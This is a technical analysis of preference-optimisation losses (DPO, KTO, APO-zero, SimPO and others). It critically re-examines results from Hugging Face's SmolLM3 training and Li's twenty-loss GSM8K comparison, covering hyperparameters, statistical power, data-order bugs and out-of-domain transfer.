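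Karouzos and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for both DPO and KTO, but DPO's learning rate was more than 12 times KTO's. DPO's higher scores and greater loss of diversity could therefore both come partly from larger updates.

The headline gaps for DPO and KTO also come from different pipelines. Karouzos and colleagues compare a gap of 31.78 points for DPO with one of 38.00 for KTO, but the DPO model had gone through SFT and the KTO model had not. Comparing like with like reverses the order:

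| SFT before preference training | DPO: Reddit, news | DPO gap | KTO: Reddit, news | KTO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.17, 38.29 | 46.88 | 79.00, 41.00 | 38.00 |
| Reddit summaries | 89.87, 58.09 | 31.78 | 81.06, 51.10 | 29.96 |

KTO has the smaller gap in both rows. On the news articles, KTO outperforms DPO without SFT, but DPO does better after SFT. ORPO's news score also varied with the SFT stage, at 47.60% in one case and 35.30% in the other. A developer choosing a loss for transfer therefore has to consider the SFT stage as well.

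Each shift was tested in only one direction. No model was trained on news preferences and tested on Reddit, so it is hard to separate the effect of changing domains from the 29-point gap that Llama had before any training.

None of these three studies trained a model with APO-zero or APO-down. KTO is the nearest substitute for APO-zero, but a loose one, because Karouzos and colleagues split the pairs into separate examples, and doing so had changed D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results by several points. APO-down has no comparable substitute, so these experiments can't show whether lowering the probability of weak source-domain responses would help or harm a strong model in a new domain.

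## Comparing the losses on trained and untrained tasks

While developing SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face compared APO-zero with other losses and found that APO-zero gave the best overall results on tasks outside the preference data. Hugging Face announced the model's release in *SmolLM3* (2025) and described the experiments in more detail in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). A larger comparison, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), seems to contradict this result. Li trained one model with DPO and 19 alternatives, including a version of APO, and found none of the alternatives significantly better than DPO.

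### How Hugging Face chose APO-zero

SmolLM3 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and preference training had to cover both modes. For direct answers, the developers used a Tülu 3 dataset of pairs about following precise instructions. They knew of no preference data with written reasoning, so for the reasoning mode they generated new pairs from the same prompts. They used Qwen3-32B's responses as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones, assuming the larger model's response would reliably be better.

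Hugging Face trained with each loss for one pass and tested the models on IFEval, the benchmark closest to the training data, and on others such as AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points in both modes. It also had the best overall out-of-domain performance, so the team used it for the remaining experiments.

The 15 to 20 points are the gain over the model before preference training, not over DPO, so any of the losses might have produced much of it. The loss with the best overall out-of-domain result did not necessarily improve every other benchmark, since a loss can rank first by lowering scores the least.

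The reasoning pairs suit APO-zero well. SmolLM3 significantly outperformed Qwen3-1.7B without written reasoning, so its answers are probably better than Qwen3-0.6B's and worse than Qwen3-32B's.

But APO-zero doesn't always succeed when the chosen responses come from a stronger model. It made Llama worse on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' Stronger Preferred dataset, where the rejected responses were Llama's own answers. SmolLM3's rejected responses came from a weaker model. Qwen3-32B had also written part of the reasoning data for SmolLM3's supervised fine-tuning, so SmolLM3 had already been trained on text in the style of the chosen responses. Either difference could explain why a stronger model's answers worked for SmolLM3.

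### Learning rate, dataset size and beta

Hugging Face then tried learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ for APO-zero, having used $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. A rate about ten times smaller than the SFT rate improved both the reasoning mode and the direct-answer mode, but anything higher made the reasoning mode worse. Direct answers did best at $5\times10^{-6}$, but mostly because of one programming benchmark, so the developers chose $10^{-6}$ for the final model. They recommend trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate.

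Performance was stable from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, except in the reasoning mode, where it dropped above 100,000 pairs. This drop was smaller than the effect of a poor learning rate. The final model was trained on 169,000 pairs, although models trained on fewer pairs also outperformed the SFT model.

The developers tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99, and 0.1 worked best in both modes. Lower values left the model worse than it had been after SFT, while direct answers changed little across several values. The developers describe a low $\beta$ as keeping the policy close to the reference model and a high $\beta$ as letting it follow the preference data, so they conclude that matching the data is more useful than staying close to the reference model.

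This is the reverse of what $\beta$ does in both DPO and APO-zero. APO-zero's push falls to half its initial size when the implicit reward is about 1.76 away from zero:

| $\beta$ | Change in log-probability that halves the push |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.8 |

At $\beta=0.01$, the loss does little to limit how far the policy moves from its reference model. The poor results with low values therefore suggest that SmolLM3 had moved too far, but its developers concluded the opposite. The developers also suggest using values above 0.1, although their best result was at 0.1.

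The confusion may come from the first training step. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the tool the developers used, describes $\beta$ as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". A higher $\beta$ makes the first gradient larger, but optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel this difference, and the gradient then shrinks sooner.

These settings can also affect which loss appears best. Hugging Face chose APO-zero before running these experiments, so another loss might have done better with a learning rate or $\beta$ tuned for it. Values of $\beta$ also aren't directly comparable across losses, because $\beta$ sets a fixed target in IPO but not in DPO.

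### Twenty losses on school mathematics

Papers usually test a new loss with their own models, datasets and software, so an apparent improvement may come from something other than the loss. Li built a framework called OXRL in which the losses instead share the same code for loading models, preparing data and training.

For the main comparison of losses, Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each variant, for 100 runs in total. Li trained the models on GSM8K problems and tested them on the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the losses described in earlier sections.

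| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 |

With 19 comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Only SimPO's difference had a p-value below the resulting threshold of about 0.0026. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO. The paper compares this result to a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, which found that most variants failed to beat the original under controlled conditions.

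The test was too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. But if both losses vary as much as DPO did, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. Even under a generous approximation, an observed difference then has to exceed about 4.3 points to meet the corrected threshold. An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of at least 5.5 points. ORPO and DPO-Positive may well be better than DPO on this task.

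Those two losses and Cal-DPO all support the chosen response more than DPO does. SFT, which only raises the probability of good responses, scored even higher in a separate set of runs, at 54.36%. These results tentatively suggest that raising the probability of correct solutions helped the 1.5B model, but Oh and colleagues found that DPO-Positive helped only one of their three models on mathematics and harmed the other two.

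Some of the low scores may also reflect the settings. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO. With these values, the chosen response reaches the target gap only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, so its tokens must typically be about 148 times as likely. The settings in the earlier example, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, require a difference of only 0.5. Li's version therefore kept pushing almost every pair at nearly full strength, with no reference model to limit the movement. Its poor result is weak evidence of how SimPO performs with more usual settings.

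Li lists Cal-DPO among the losses with "pathological training" because its final loss was between 10 and 45. But Cal-DPO's formula gives an initial loss of 50.7 when $\beta=0.1$, since both log-ratios start 5 away from their targets. If Li used that formula, a final loss in this range means training had moved part of the way towards the targets rather than failed.

### Which version of APO, and how many different runs

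Li calls the APO variant "anchored preference" and does not specify whether it is APO-zero or APO-down. The oxRL framework's documentation, *An Claude-friendly framework for any post-training*, describes the variant as "Anchored to reference with adaptive margin". This description fits neither loss well, because APO-zero has no margin term and APO-down's margin term does not adapt.

The short descriptions are unreliable, though. Li's paper expands ODPO as "Online DPO", while the documentation calls it "Offset DPO" and lists online DPO separately. We can't tell which APO loss Li ran without the code used in the experiment. Until we know, we can't count the result as evidence against APO-zero, which Hugging Face chose.

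The result is uncertain even for the loss that was tested, whichever it was. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between APO and DPO runs from about −5.4 to +2.0 points, so APO could be clearly worse than DPO or slightly better.

That calculation treats the five runs as independent, and they may not have been. Repeated runs normally use different random orders of the training examples, but Li later discovered that the framework never passed the random seed to the component that shuffles the data. As a result, three runs of DPO at 1.5B had all scored exactly 51.18%. After fixing the fault, Li trained three new DPO models, which scored between 48.22% and 49.58%. The original data order had evidently favoured DPO, giving a score about 2 points above the new average. That difference is larger than the 1.7 points by which APO trailed DPO.

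Of the 20 variants compared, 12 had identical final losses in all five runs, but Li does not say which. All 20 still show some variation in accuracy, even though identical training should produce identical models and Li tested them without random sampling. After the correction, Li retrained models with SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO but not with APO, so the APO comparison remains unresolved.

The corrected runs also suggest that the choice of loss can change scores by more than the 1 point or so that Li estimated. IPO's three runs scored between 52.01% and 52.54%, so its worst run was 2.4 points better than DPO's best. At this size, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other before the correction and 3.2 points apart after it.

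### Model size and answer format

Li's other main claim is that the ranking of the methods reverses as models get larger. The next table compares accuracy on GSM8K at two model sizes. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts answers that can be extracted from other formats.

| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
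| None | 31.16 | 75.82 | – |
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

With strict scoring, SFT drops from first place at 1.5B to last at 7B, while SimPO rises from last to first. With flexible scoring, however, SimPO comes fourth at 7B, less than a point above SFT, so its lead under strict scoring comes from the format of its answers. Li recognises that format causes the reversal but recommends SimPO for models of 7B and above. Based on the same results, a developer who needs correct answers in any format would choose DPO.

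Format had an even larger effect on the 3B model. Before training, it scored 10.69% with strict scoring and 62.93% with flexible scoring. In the original runs, SFT and DPO raised the strict score to 18.04% and 16.45%, but lowered the flexible score to 44.28% and 42.91%. The flexible score is the better measure if the developer cares more about mathematical ability, and the strict score is better if they care more about answers that another program can read.

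Li trained the smaller models in full but used LoRA for the 7B model, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also applied it to the 3B model and found almost no difference from full training. SimPO scored 6.90% with both methods, and the original SFT score was 18.04% with both. Such different training methods are unlikely to produce identical scores, so the check needs repeating. Li did not train the 7B model in full, which would have been the most direct test.

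The 7B runs may also have differed in length. Training with SimPO took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B on the same kind of processor, a much larger increase than the model's size would explain. Li also did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the data order. With strict scoring, SimPO solved 26 more of the 1,319 problems than DPO.

These results only partly support Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that pairwise losses, which compare the two responses, sometimes do better than pointwise ones. In Li's 7B runs with strict scoring, the pairwise losses DPO, IPO and SimPO all beat KTO, a pointwise loss. With flexible scoring, SimPO scored below KTO, and at 1.5B KTO also beat DPO.

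A ranking from one model size may still fail at another, even if Li's evidence for a complete reversal is weak. Li raises this objection to *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher and colleagues (2025), which compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at a single scale. An even split would give each algorithm about 200 runs, compared with five for each of Li's variants. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* also varied the tasks, rewards and hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate), so it could show how much a ranking depends on those choices. Li's design could not show this because its settings were mostly fixed, but it could show an effect of model size.

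### No harm is not the same as a gain

Li also tested the models on three benchmarks unrelated to school mathematics. ARC-Challenge contains science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in percentage points. SGRPO is the framework's standard version of GRPO.

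| Training | GSM8K, 1.5B | Average of other tasks, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | Average of other tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +23.2 | −0.22 | +0.6 | −0.11 |
| DPO | +17.9 | −0.06 | +8.0 | −0.21 |
| IPO | +21.1 | −0.04 | +5.5 | +0.16 |
| KTO | +20.0 | +0.14 | +4.4 | −0.22 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | −0.29 | +10.0 | −0.56 |
| SGRPO | +26.8 | +0.18 | – | – |

At 1.5B parameters, the six methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.47 points apart on the other tasks. The six did not include APO. Li infers that the choice of algorithm does not matter outside the training distribution.

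Training on school mathematics left performance on these benchmarks almost unchanged, so the scores cannot show whether one loss transfers gains better than another. No method did noticeable harm, which is reassuring, but the results are of little use to a developer who hopes preference training will improve other tasks.

The benchmarks could also miss many kinds of harm. In these three tests, the model writes nothing and is scored on the probabilities it gives to a few fixed options, so it could become repetitive, start refusing harmless requests or write much longer answers without losing points. Likelihood displacement can move probability to bad responses, and a multiple-choice test detects this only if those responses are among the options.

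Training may have been too short to change performance much on untrained tasks. Each run made three passes over 400 small batches, and the framework combined eight batches into each update. Except in the 7B runs, this gives 150 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. GSM8K scores could still rise a lot at 1.5B because they depend heavily on putting answers in the right format.

MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is closer to the training data. Five methods at 1.5B parameters scored between 26.50% and 27.04%. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. Li gives no score for the model before training, so it's unclear whether the methods improved its performance, harmed it or made no difference.

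Hugging Face reports that SmolLM3 improved on mathematics, science, programming, chat and multilingual tasks as well as on instruction following. These results come from the final training run, which used the much broader Tülu 3 preference data and reasoning pairs on the same range of subjects. They are good evidence that preference training can improve many abilities at once, but weaker evidence of transfer, because the pairs covered many of those abilities. The earlier experiment, which used only instruction-following pairs, is a better test of transfer to mathematics.

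SmolLM3 lost some of its ability to use long texts, as measured by the RULER benchmark. Hugging Face traced most of this to an earlier stage of training on reasoning. The preference data may also have contributed, because the developers limited it to 24,000 tokens, while the model can accept up to 128,000, and a loss that anchors the responses in its pairs can't protect an ability that those pairs never exercise. To restore this ability, the developers averaged the parameters of several APO-trained versions, then combined the result, weighted at 90%, with an earlier version that handled long texts well, weighted at 10%. The combined model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

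In another example from the playbook, the benefit of DPO was mostly confined to mathematics. Phi-4-Mini had already been through two rounds of training on another model's reasoning. DPO on sampled solutions then raised its score on two mathematics tests, from 43.3% to 50.0% on AIME24 and from 89.3% to 93.6% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions, the score rose only from 48.3% to 49.0%. MATH-500 had less room for improvement than GPQA Diamond but still improved more, so the difference isn't due to harder tests being harder to improve on.

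### Whether the two comparisons conflict

Hugging Face found APO-zero best overall, while Li found no variant of DPO worth using. These findings don't conflict on out-of-domain tasks, because Li never tested APO on any. On the trained task, Hugging Face's gain of 15 to 20 points comes from comparing APO-zero with no preference training, while Li's null result comes from comparing APO with DPO. Li's DPO runs also improved on the untrained model, by 17.9 points at 1.5B.

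The source of the pairs is another reason to expect different results. Li generated the preference data through "model self-play" on the GSM8K training problems. If this means the model wrote both responses and Li preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones, APO-zero and DPO both start by making correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The losses differ only once the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses have moved apart, which may hardly happen in 150 updates.

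SmolLM3's reasoning pairs came from two other models, one much stronger than SmolLM3. Likelihood displacement would probably do more harm with these pairs, so an anchor that keeps the chosen responses likely should matter more.

This explanation is an inference from how the losses work, and neither study tested it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results partly support it, since APO-zero's lead over DPO was larger on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions than on Llama's own responses. Razin and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since severe displacement occurred even when the model had written both responses.

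The explanation also depends on what Li means by self-play. In some self-play methods, the chosen response is a reference solution and only the rejected one comes from the model. If Li used such a method, the pairs would resemble Stronger Preferred more than Llama's own responses, and the anchor should matter. The high scores of ORPO and DPO-Positive would fit this reading, as both losses add a term that favours the chosen response.

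A direct test would train the same model with DPO and APO-zero on both kinds of pairs, tune each loss separately and measure the quality of written answers on tasks outside the training data. It would also need repeated runs with different data orders, and the difference between the losses would have to exceed the 2 points that changing the order alone produced in Li's DPO runs.
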